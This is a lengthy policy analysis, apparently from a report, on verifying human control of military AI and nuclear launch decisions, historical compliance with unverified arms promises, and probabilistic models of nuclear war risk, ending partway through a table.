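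A state can gather intelligence on another state's weapons without its permission. Gubrud and Altmann expect that a militarily powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing in its fully autonomous mode, and that such a large programme would be hard to hide. This is plausible for drone swarms but less so for a small change to an existing weapon, which engineers could test largely in simulation. Open sources also help. SIPRI (2026) used technical, media and industry reports to compare the uses of AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States, because the three governments' official positions were unclear. A technical article can show what interests engineers, but it may describe something the armed forces never adopt.

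People who work on the weapons may be the best source. Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Yarynich, and Coe and Vaynman recount that the world learned of the hidden parts of Iraq's weapons programmes only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Gubrud and Altmann would require soldiers and citizens to report violations, but that would mean little in a country that imprisons people who do. Intelligence is also much better at exposing a violation than at establishing that there isn't one. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons, largely because they presumed it was good at hiding them. Finding no evidence of a secret launch program would probably do just as little to reassure a suspicious government.

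### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann gave up on proving that a weapon has no autonomous mode. They proposed instead a way to check afterwards whether a person had ordered a particular attack. It relies on a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash. The scheme has six steps:

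1. The operator's console records what the operator sees and does, including video of their hands on the controls. The operator and the responsible commander each have an identity code, perhaps on a physical key without which the weapon won't work.
2. The operator selects a target and orders the attack. The state keeps the stretch of the recording that leads up to and includes those commands.
3. A sealed device on the console, called a "glass box" because its design is public, stores a hash of that recording and the time of the order.
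4. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fires.
5. Inspectors from an international organisation visit periodically, check both boxes and copy the hashes and times.
6. If someone later alleges that the weapon acted alone, the organisation asks the state for the recording. Inspectors calculate its hash again and compare it with their copy. They also check that the order came before the shot.

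The state would keep its recordings to itself unless someone questioned an attack, and even then it could limit what it disclosed to selected details. The scheme would therefore require it to reveal unusually little secret information. Gubrud and Altmann say that a leak of the inspectors' database would expose only "strings of gibberish", but this seems slightly too optimistic, since the times in the database would show when and how often a state had used its weapons.

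A state could cheat in several ways. It could keep unregistered weapons without glass boxes. It could feed false video to the console, and the hash would seal the false recording just as it would a true one. Software could also issue the commands while an officer's key sat in the console. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person issued a command. Jamming is a problem even for an honest state, because a weapon that has lost its link can't receive the code from the console.

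The scheme also needs someone willing to demand an explanation. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request "challenge inspections" of one another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place.

An authentic record might still show an operator approving every target within two seconds. To exclude that, Gubrud and Altmann would add standards for the commander and the operator. The commander must have enough information to tell fighters from civilians and to weigh the expected harm, "without relying on machine assessment", and must otherwise hold fire. The operator must select the target and start the attack through unmistakable actions, and must refuse to use a system that doesn't allow this. With these standards, an investigator could judge from a recording whether humans were in control. The standards would also rule out much of how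 modern armed forces work, such as picking targets from a list compiled by Maven, which relies on machine assessment from the beginning.

Records of this kind are less useful for nuclear weapons. They could show who judged a warning during an exercise or false alarm and how long that took, but if a machine launched a weapon, the records would reveal it only afterwards.

### Inspecting 20 weapons out of 200

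Random inspections are another option, and a simple calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on their quality. A state has 200 armed drones and has secretly installed forbidden software on 10 of them so they can attack without approval. Inspectors pick 20 drones at random.

The first calculation assumes that an inspection always finds the software if it is there. The inspectors then fail only if all 10 forbidden drones are among the 180 they don't inspect. The chance that the first forbidden drone goes uninspected is 180/200. If it does, the chance for the second is 179/199, and so on down to 171/191 for the tenth. The product of these chances is about 34%, so the inspectors have about a 66% chance of catching at least one forbidden drone.

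If an inspection spots the software only one time in ten, the chance of catching the state falls to about 10%, because the 20 drones include one forbidden drone on average.

| Drones inspected | Chance of a find if inspections are perfect | Chance if each spots the software one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 10% |
| 51 | 95% | 23% |
| 200 | 100% | 65% |

Inspecting the whole fleet with the poor method is about as good as inspecting a tenth of it with the perfect one. In the earlier illustration of Coe and Vaynman's model, the watching state needed a 44% chance of detection when cheating was very valuable and 11% when it was less valuable. One round of perfect inspections per period would meet both thresholds, but the poor inspections would meet neither.

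The right-hand column is still optimistic, because it assumes that every inspection gives an independent one-in-ten chance. If the inspectors' method cannot recognise this particular software, they could inspect all 200 drones and find nothing. Even the perfect method fails if the state can update the drones by radio, because it can remove the forbidden software before a visit and restore it afterwards. Sampling doesn't help much with nuclear command either, since a country has only one such system and would need only one hidden way to bypass its officers.

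### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Most recent proposals try to make promises more precise and leave verification for later. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggested that Trump and Xi have their governments work out how to implement and verify human control over nuclear weapons. CNAS (2026) proposed moving talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could work out details. Chinese analysts have been more cautious. Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that runs the unofficial dialogue with the Brookings Institution, preferred that the two governments deepen principles they already share instead of "rushing into" substantive military talks or technical cooperation. The trade-off between transparency and security could explain some of that caution, because the weaker nuclear power usually has more to lose from showing how its forces work.

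The participants in that dialogue have produced the most detailed ideas. Kahl suggested in Sisson's collection that the two militaries exchange their principles for testing AI, along with documents on their procedures, but not code. He also suggested a pledge that a person would have to approve any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as when one side's aircraft intercepts the other's. The two forces watch each other closely in these encounters, so each side would soon see unusual behaviour, though it couldn't tell whether a person or a program was responsible.

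Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese participants, wrote that asserting human control isn't enough, because its credibility "must be demonstrable". He observed that in many systems with a human nominally in or on the loop, the person only gives formal approval. He proposed that militaries log the errors of their AI systems by type and report regularly on cases where a system's decisions differed greatly from what people expected. Such a log could help show whether officers notice mistakes, if a state were willing to share it.

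In September 2026 Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published further recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed three further measures:

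- explicit red lines against AI that independently decides to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems;
- a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different levels of autonomy;
- a military hotline for AI incidents, on which one side could say that a strange operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

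The shared definition matters most for verification, because nobody can check a promise without knowing what would break it. For the Lima statement, a usable definition would have to specify whether an officer must see the data behind a warning, how much time is enough to decide, and whether a state may own an automated launch system that it keeps switched off. Observers could use each answer to work out what to look for, but governments that have so far kept their wording loose would be bound to more specific commitments.

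A ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command would be harder to check than the definition suggests. The victim might find the intruding code but not know whether a person had sent it. The hotline is supposed to help, but it depends on somebody answering. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who recalls that Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A caller could also falsely claim that an attack was an accident, though sealed records like Gubrud and Altmann's could later support an honest explanation. When the recommendations appeared, neither government had publicly endorsed them.

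Some researchers want to use hardware for these checks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that would attach to AI chips and verify how the chips are used. It mainly concerns data centres, and its discussion of drones and other weapons is openly speculative. If a device only verifies, a state could stop the checks and break its promise at any moment. The arrangement could still last if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other stopped, but a state at war might be willing to accept that response.

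### Would leaders keep control anyway?

Verification may be unnecessary if leaders want to keep humans in control for their own reasons. No president or party chief wants a program to start a nuclear war without their approval. Lonergan adds that China's leaders see AI as a risk to the regime and the party as well as to international security, which gives them another reason to keep it away from their most powerful weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this is the case where a state would gain less from cheating than cheating would cost. They set it aside because such a state would comply even without a deal.

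The reply is persuasive for some actions and weak for others.

| Action | Why a leader would keep people in charge | What pushes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a nuclear war without being under attack | The decision is the gravest a leader can make, and there is time to make it | Almost nothing |
| Firing before incoming missiles land | A person might recognise a false alarm | A deadline of minutes |
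| Retaliating after an attack that may kill the leadership | A machine might mistake an accident for an attack | Fear that nobody will be left to give the order |
| Judging whether a warning is real | Officers provide a second opinion | Software is faster and cheaper, and the leader gives up no authority |
| Carrying out a launch order | Officers can catch a forged or mistaken order | Officers can also disobey a real one |
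| Attacking with conventional autonomous weapons | Fewer accidents and attacks on the wrong target | Jamming, speed, and too few operators for too many drones |

The argument is strongest for the first row, an unprovoked nuclear attack. Such an attack is a political choice, and the Arms Control Association notes that leaders outside a launch-on-warning scenario may have days or weeks to deliberate. A leader with that much time has hardly any reason to hand the decision to software, so it would be reasonable to believe a promise to keep humans in control of it, even without inspections.

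The argument is weaker when a leader fears that an enemy's first strike will leave nobody in charge. The Soviet designers of Perimeter took that fear seriously enough to consider a version without a crew, and North Korea's 2022 law openly responds to it. The leaders in these cases still wanted control, but they wanted it to outlast them, and an automatic response is one way to achieve that.

A leader's control is also different from human control. A ruler who distrusts his generals might prefer machines that always obey to officers who might refuse to launch. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that if a country's military consisted largely of AI, whoever controlled the AI would in effect control the country. That prospect would frighten some leaders and tempt others, depending on who they thought would control the AI.

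Self-interest does little to keep humans judging warnings, because a leader can hand this work to software and still make the final decision. It does even less to keep humans in control of conventional autonomous weapons, because an army has an obvious military reason to let drones that lose contact with their operators finish an attack alone. Verification would be most useful in these two areas, but they are also among the hardest to verify.

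Even a state that never intends to cheat can gain from being able to prove it. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but its failure to convince others of this was disastrous for it. A nuclear power might put its missiles on higher alert if it believed its rival had automated a launch, even if the rival had in fact kept humans in control.

Inspections and self-interest also share the weakness that they give the most reassurance in peacetime, when inspectors can travel and leaders have time to think. Perimeter was meant to be switched on in a crisis, so inspectors who visited the bunker in peacetime would have found a crew of officers on duty and an inactive system.

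## Do states keep arms promises that nobody can check?

States sometimes keep arms promises that nobody can check. The United States and Russia carried out most of the cuts in short-range nuclear weapons that their presidents announced in 1991 and 1992, though neither could inspect the other. But the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme to make them. No war ever tested the Soviet pledge of 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first or the 1994 agreements between nuclear powers to stop aiming missiles at each other, so compliance with those two is harder to judge. These four cases are the closest precedents for a promise of human control, but they do not provide a usable compliance rate.

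### The pledge not to go first

In June 1982 Leonid Brezhnev promised the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The obligation, set out in *Message from L.I. Brezhnev* (1982), took effect at once. He left himself room to go back on it by adding that Soviet policy would "continue to take into account how the other nuclear Powers act".

Inspectors can't check intentions, so outsiders had to judge the pledge by Soviet plans, training and weapons. In 1987 a Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, said in an interview that the army had removed all mention of a nuclear first strike from its regulations and field manuals. NIPP's *A Net Assessment of Nuclear Policies* (2021) calls his statement misinformed or, more likely, propaganda. It bases this on records from East Germany, whose army had trained for war under Soviet command. NIPP is a Virginia think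 tank that argues against a similar American pledge.

About 25,000 of those records passed to the German Defence Ministry when Germany reunified in 1990, although the East Germans had destroyed many others. The ministry's 1992 report, *Military Planning of the Warsaw Pact in Central Europe*, describes plans for a rapid attack deep into France. In a 1980 exercise, the first wave of Soviet and East German forces had about 840 tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for regional war. Exercises in these years included surprise nuclear first strikes as well as retaliation.

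But the 1980 exercise took place two years before the pledge, so it isn't evidence that anyone broke it. The ministry also found that for some time after 1981 the exercise records contained no operational plans for nuclear use. Such plans reappeared in 1988, and a 1989 staff exercise involved 76 nuclear weapons in the border areas of Schleswig-Holstein.

The gap fits Chervov's account, but it has other possible explanations. IDA found that by 1982 nuclear signalling through exercises had shifted to less visible forms. The Pact also routinely destroyed the papers of its "Soyuz" exercises, and only some of those from 1983 survived. In them, the Pact's commander, Marshal Viktor Kulikov, said that a future war would require taking "the entire arsenal of weapons of mass destruction" into account.

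Former Soviet officers disagree about whether the Soviet Union planned to strike first. Matvei Burlakov, who had commanded Soviet forces in Germany, said in a 2005 interview that the plan was to strike first, whatever the foreign minister might have promised. Maloney (2015), in *Dangerously Straining the System*, quotes him as saying that "the military had other ideas". Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, summarise a Pentagon-funded study in which other officers said the Soviet Union never intended to start a nuclear war. The study's analysts thought people who saw a first-strike policy in the East German files had confused it with pre-emption, which means firing at an enemy who is already preparing to fire.

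That distinction matters for judging Soviet motives, but pre-emption would still break the pledge, because a government that pre-empts uses nuclear weapons first. If it has misread the enemy's preparations, it starts a nuclear war while believing that it is defending itself. A declassified CIA study held by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, judged that Soviet leaders would approve first use only to pre-empt large-scale nuclear use by NATO or to prevent general defeat. Both situations would arise only in a war.

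The Soviet Union probably kept the option of using nuclear weapons first after renouncing it, though it may have trained for it less. When Russia formally dropped the no-first-use pledge in 1993, the Clinton White House said the United States and its allies had never taken it as a serious guide to Soviet behaviour, according to NIPP.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

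Soviet leaders started a large new biological weapons programme at about the time they joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that passed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

The first strong outside evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The argument lasted more than a decade, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

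By then, people from the programme had explained much of the rest. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts continued to deny that the work was for weapons. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

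The Soviet Union violated a legally binding treaty for most of two decades, and outsiders could not prove that such a large programme existed until insiders talked. It seems to have done this partly because it believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but without inspections it could not prove this to a suspicious Soviet general.

### Parallel cuts

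On 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and take tactical weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin repeated and slightly extended them after the Soviet Union collapsed. These promises became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

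The presidents did not provide for verification or data exchange. Gorbachev proposed a binding, verifiable treaty, but the Americans were not ready to negotiate one. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, describe the disagreements that followed. Each side had promised to move some warheads to "central storage". The Americans took this to mean sites far from missile and ship bases, while the Russians included any site run by the defence ministry's nuclear custodians, even one at a naval base next to the ships. The two governments had promised percentage cuts without giving starting totals, so outsiders could not work out how many warheads should remain.

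The United States finished in 2003, five years late. Russia said in 2004 that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75%, and six months later that it no longer considered itself bound. Sokov and Potter think that Russia still completed the promised cuts within two or three years. In 2018 Russia's foreign ministry unexpectedly called the initiatives "fully relevant". An unofficial estimate puts the Soviet stockpile at almost 22,000 tactical weapons in 1991, which would leave roughly 5,000 after a 75% cut.

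Of the four cases, this one gives the strongest support for trusting an unverified promise, because the two countries together removed at least 25,000 weapons. Outsiders still can't confirm that Russia met every part of its promise.

### Missiles aimed at the sea

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that by the end of May neither country would aim its strategic missiles at the other on a day-to-day basis. Russia made similar agreements that year with Britain and China. The United States aimed its land-based missiles at the open ocean, so that a missile fired by accident would probably land in water.

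Outsiders cannot see where a missile in its silo is aimed. The agreements included no checks, and little evidence has since emerged about whether Russia complied. The promise is also easy to reverse. Bruce Blair and two colleagues wrote in *Scientific American* in 1997 that crews could load the old targets back into the guidance computers within seconds. The Pentagon still listed open-ocean targeting as its practice in 2010. It had little reason to stop, because the practice reduced the damage from an accidental launch and would barely delay a launch in a war.

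### Which cases come closest?

| Promise | How a state could hide a breach | Time needed to reverse | When cheating would be tempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first use | By keeping its war plans secret | Minutes | When leaders expect a nuclear attack or a defeat |
| No biological weapons | By disguising laboratories as civilian ones | Months or years, if it has destroyed its stocks | In peacetime, especially if it thinks a rival is cheating |
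| Cuts in tactical weapons | By keeping warheads in guarded storage | Days for stored warheads, years for dismantled ones | When conventional forces look weak |
| No missiles aimed at each other | By changing data inside a computer | Seconds | As soon as war looks likely |
| Human control of a nuclear launch | By keeping an automatic mode switched off | Perhaps minutes, if the system exists | When leaders fear that a first strike will kill them |

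The 1994 agreements are closest in mechanism to a promise of human control, because they concern a computer setting that others can't see and that an officer can change back in a crisis. The no-first-use pledge is closest in the kind of decision it restricts, one a leader would face only in the worst hours of a war. Cuts in tactical weapons are the best kept of the four promises but the least relevant comparison, because a government that has dismantled a warhead cannot quickly reverse the decision.

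The biological programme may be the better guide for conventional autonomous weapons. An army could gain from cheating in peacetime by developing and testing such weapons, and could do much of the work in laboratories and factories that also serve civilians.

### Promising what one already intends to do

A state can comply fully with a treaty that has no effect on what it does. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign treaties that require little change. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states usually comply with treaties and concluded that enforcement matters little. They measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it moves a state from what it would have done without one.

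Suppose that 80 out of 100 governments would never automate a launch, even without a promise, and that only those 80 promise not to. Compliance is then 100%, but the promise has not prevented any government from automating a launch, and the 20 that might do so have not made it.

In many of the historical cases, states had their own reasons to do what they promised. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, and Britain had given up its offensive programme in the 1950s. Their compliance is therefore little evidence of the treaty's influence. In 1991 Bush wanted Soviet tactical nuclear weapons out of unstable republics, and the American military wanted to get rid of its own. According to Sokov and Potter, the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed eliminating all tactical weapons at sea, but civilians in the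 Pentagon insisted on keeping some in storage. Gorbachev also worried about losing control of warheads, after militants in Azerbaijan had tried to seize some. Russia kept cutting its arsenal after disowning the promise, which also suggests that something other than the promise was driving the cuts.

Statistics can overstate a treaty's effect if the governments that join were already likely to comply. Beth Simmons found that governments which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) took into account which governments had chosen to accept the rule, and most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar governments that had and hadn't accepted it, and found that an effect remained. The question is hard to settle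 even with decades of data on many countries, and nobody has that much data on nuclear promises.

A promise can predict what a government will do, even if it doesn't influence the government, as long as governments that plan to break the promise have a strong reason not to make it. They have very little reason to avoid a promise that nobody can check, and the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty while preparing to violate it. Talmadge, Narang and Michelini (2024), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, studied how rivals reacted to Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges and concluded that rivals believe such a pledge only if relations are already fairly good or the state's military is unable to strike first. Rivals would presumably also disbelieve a promise of human control from a hostile state that could automate its launches.

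### Evidence that promises change behaviour

An unverified promise might still matter for two main reasons. A state may be embarrassed to break a public promise, and its officials may build procedures around the promise that outlast the original motive for making it.

Experiments offer some evidence that leaders lose public support when they break promises. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Jack Levy and colleagues asked Americans to judge an imaginary president who either threatened to intervene in a foreign conflict and then stayed out, or promised to stay out and then intervened. The president lost support in both cases, but less for breaking the promise to stay out, partly because of how the public treated new information. This is a problem for promises of restraint, because a leader who turned on an automatic launch system would almost certainly have new information to cite, such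 as intelligence that the enemy was about to strike. The leader may also face few consequences in a country where people can't criticise them, or if the system is secret and nobody knows about it.

The evidence on procedures is stronger. Koch (2012) recounts in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that on the morning after Bush's 1991 announcement, crews at a base in North Dakota taxied away the bombers that had been on alert. Crews at bases across the country did the same, and by the end of the day the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years. This step, unlike the dismantling of warheads, could have been reversed quickly, yet the government left bombers off continuous alert for decades. It may have done so because the Cold War ended and not because of the promise, but the announcement at least set the day the routine changed.

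China has done more to match its forces to its promise. It pledged in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept its operational warheads in central stores, away from the missiles. Mount (2024), in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, explains that units would have had to collect and fit the warheads before a strike. Storing warheads separately restrains a government even in a crisis, because collecting and fitting them takes time. But a government can relax this practice without changing its promise. SIPRI estimated in 2024 that China might have begun to keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime.

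The Soviet record is more ambiguous. Some evidence suggests that political leaders pushed a reluctant military to bring its doctrine into line with the 1982 pledge. NIPP cites a Soviet official, Andrei Kokoshin, who said that the defence minister had written an article that year to answer critics inside the armed forces. This slightly supports Chervov, since officers rarely oppose a slogan that has no consequences. But rewriting a manual does not remove a capability, as shipping warheads to a distant store does. An IDA study of whether the United States should make a no-first-use pledge concluded that declared policy does not affect miscalculation in a crisis. That may be right about words alone, but it seems too sweeping for a declaration that changes where the warheads are.

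A promise of human control could be slow or quick to undo, depending on how the control is built. If a launch needs two officers to turn keys that are physically wired into the system, a government would need months to design and install a replacement, so the promise would probably survive a week-long crisis. If the officers only press "confirm" on a screen, an engineer could remove that step with a software update.

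### Is there a base rate?

A base rate is the share of past cases in which something happened, and forecasters often start from one. The cases here are one promise that states largely kept, one that a state clearly broke, and two with an uncertain result. Counting both uncertain cases as kept gives three out of four, and counting both as broken gives one out of four. A standard calculation that assumes no prior opinion about the rate gives a 95% range of about 28% to 95% in the first case and 5% to 72% in the second, so almost any rate is compatible with one count or the other.

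The compliance rate also depends on which states are counted. More than 180 states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and investigators have exposed only a handful as violators. Compliance among all members therefore appears to be above 95%, mostly because few of them ever wanted such weapons. Among the treaty's three official custodians, the American, British and Soviet governments, only two of the three complied.

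The four cases are also not a random sample. They are famous, and all of them involve Moscow. Historians know as much as they do because the Soviet Union collapsed, East Germany's files fell into Western hands and scientists defected. A state that broke a similar promise without being found out would be counted as having complied. States may also have kept dull promises that nobody wrote about, so the sample could either understate or overstate how often states cheat.

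The remaining problem is that nearly all the data comes from peacetime, and more data of the same kind would not solve it. The Soviet no-first-use pledge lasted 11 years without a violation, but the Soviet Union and NATO fought no war in which it could have been violated. The pledge came closest to a test in November 1983, 17 months after Brezhnev made it, when NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack in an exercise called Able Archer. According to US intelligence records released through the National Security Archive, Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany were on 24-hour alert, loaded with nuclear bombs, with "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons". Loading the bombs did not break the pledge, and Soviet commanders may have meant it only as a precaution, but it shows that the pledge had not stopped them from preparing to fire at short notice.

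The Second World War provides some evidence about whether states keep their promises under pressure, though other states could see these violations when they happened. The United States had accepted a rule against sinking merchant ships without warning, but hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Britain and Germany had both promised not to use poison gas, and neither used it on the battlefield against the other, although each could have retaliated in kind. Jeffrey Legro compared limits on submarines, bombing and gas in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), and found that the culture of each country's armed forces was a better explanation of which limits held than the strength of the international rule. If that applies to nuclear forces, the way a country trains its launch officers may be a better predictor of what they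 would do in a crisis than the wording its president has endorsed.

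## How do models estimate the risk of nuclear escalation?

There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so modellers can't estimate the risk of one from how often it has happened. Instead, they divide the path to such a war into steps and multiply the probabilities of each, as in the two-step example earlier. They can get rough numbers from history for the early steps, such as crises and false alarms, but almost none for a leader's decision whether to launch. They have to guess that probability, and it has a large effect on the result.

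### From a crisis over Cuba to nuclear war

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, published one of the first such models in 2008. In a later course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2012), he explains how he estimated the yearly rate of full-scale nuclear war growing out of a crisis over Cuba:

λ = λ₀ × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

| Input | Meaning | Value | Basis |
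|---|---|---|---|
| λ₀ | Rate of events that could start a crisis over Cuba | 0.06 a year | Three in 50 years: American missiles in Turkey from 1961, Ronald Reagan's threat of a new blockade in the 1980s, and American missile defences in Eastern Europe |
| P₁ | Chance that such an event leads to a crisis | 1/3 | Only the missiles in Turkey did |
| P₂ | Chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | What John F. Kennedy and his advisers said about 1962 |
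| P₃ | Chance that first use grows into full-scale war | 10% to 50% | Mostly Hellman's judgment |

The low estimate is 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year, and the high estimate is 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year. Hellman compared this risk to having 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants around one's home, assuming each has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure every year.

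The first half of Hellman's formula, λ₀ × P₁, does not depend on his debatable count of three starting events. If he had found six, λ₀ would have doubled and P₁ would have halved, because there would still have been only one crisis. The product amounts to one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. A standard 95% range for the true rate behind a single event in 50 years runs from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Hellman accepts that anything from 1% to 4% a year is arguable, a much narrower range.

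Estimates relevant to P₂ vary widely. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%, and Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because the two men did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes and gave little thought to the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had on the island. But Kennedy didn't know about the torpedoes either, and he may have meant a conventional war. If the range for P₂ starts at Bundy's 1%, Hellman's low estimate falls from 0.02% to 0.002%.

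Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that does not involve Cuba. It could still be too high if P₂ and P₃ are too high. His later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts the risk from all causes at roughly 1% a year.

### False alarms

Hellman's war grows out of a crisis that both governments know they are in. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled a war that starts with a mistake. The United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, later reduced the core of this model to one line:

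λ = λ(false alarms) × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

Each P is the chance that an alarm passes one more level of the warning system. Barrett and colleagues took the levels from the American system and assumed the Russian one works much the same way.

| Level | What triggers it | American record, 1977 to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference | A signal from one type of sensor | 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 and 255 in the seven years, from lowest to highest |
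| Threat assessment conference | A second type of sensor seems to confirm the signal | None in four of the years, two in each of the other three |
| Missile attack conference | Officers have high confidence in the attack and brief the president | None known |

P₁ is the probability that an alarm moves from the first level to the second, P₂ is the probability that it then moves to the third, and P₃ is the probability that the leader then launches. The full model adds up several such chains, with separate ones for calm periods, for crises, and for nuclear terrorism that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

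Barrett and colleagues had to estimate P₂ and P₃, the probabilities of events that had never happened. They first treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated on the number of times each event could have happened but didn't. After *n* such cases, the probability has the distribution f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, with a mean of 1/(n + 2).

They counted one case in which a leader had to decide whether to launch. In January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket off Norway that looked like a submarine-launched missile, and Boris Yeltsin activated the suitcase used to authorise a launch. It was a scientific rocket that Norway had announced in advance, but nobody had told the radar crews. Yeltsin did not launch, so *n* is 1, and the model gives a leader in calm times an average chance of 1/3 of responding to a false alarm with nuclear weapons. They found no applicable case for a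 leader in a crisis, so the average there is 1/2.

### The calculation for calm times

Barrett and colleagues ran their model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Using the average of each input gives a rough version of the calm-time chain, leaving out terrorism:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conferences in one country | (4 × 0 + 3 × 2) / 7 | 0.86 a year |
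| In both countries | 2 × 0.86 | 1.71 a year |
| Total in the 37 years from 1975 | 1.71 × 37 | 63 |
| Chance that one of them reaches a leader | 1 / (63 + 2) | 1.5% |
| False alarms that reach a leader | 1.71 × 0.0154 | 0.026 a year |
| Chance that the leader launches | 1 / (1 + 2) | 33% |
| Nuclear war by mistake in calm times | 0.026 × 0.33 | 0.009 a year |

This is close to the published result, in which calm periods contribute about one percentage point of a total of 2% a year.

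The number of false alarms has little effect on this estimate. If alarms had been half as common since 1975, the estimated risk would fall only from 0.88% to 0.85% a year. Officers would have had fewer occasions to show that they can stop an alarm, so the formula would give a higher probability that they fail to stop the next one. This would nearly cancel the benefit of having fewer alarms. Barrett and colleagues noticed a weaker form of this effect in their full results.

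The estimate depends far more on the leader's decision. If the chance that the leader launches is 1% instead of 33%, the risk falls to 0.026% a year, or about one in 3,800. The 33% comes from Yeltsin's one decision and a neutral starting assumption. The step before it is also inconsistent, because its formula uses zero for the number of alarms that have reached a leader, although the paper classes the 1995 alarm as one that did. Counting that alarm would double the result.

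| When leaders might believe a false alarm | Mean yearly risk | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calm periods and crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the crisis-only case, the top of the range is 5,000 times the bottom. The authors think some of their inputs are probably too high, but that the total could still be too low because the model leaves out many ways for the system to fail. They advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to specific values.

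### The time limit in a crisis

Crises contribute the other half of the 2%, although in the model they occur only about once every 40 years and last three weeks on average. Bruce Blair, whom Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote in *Appendix and Supplement*, reports that American officers gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and had high confidence in an attack if any two agreed. In a crisis, the intelligence already points to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. The model therefore also counts alarms from a single sensor that nobody can explain before the time to decide runs out.

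The chance that an alarm is still unexplained when the available time *w* runs out is e^(−w/y), where *y* is the average time needed to explain an alarm. The most likely value of *y* is 3.5 minutes. The last column below shows what would happen if better software halved *y*.

| What the alarm seems to show | Most likely time to decide | Chance that it is still unexplained | If software halved *y* |
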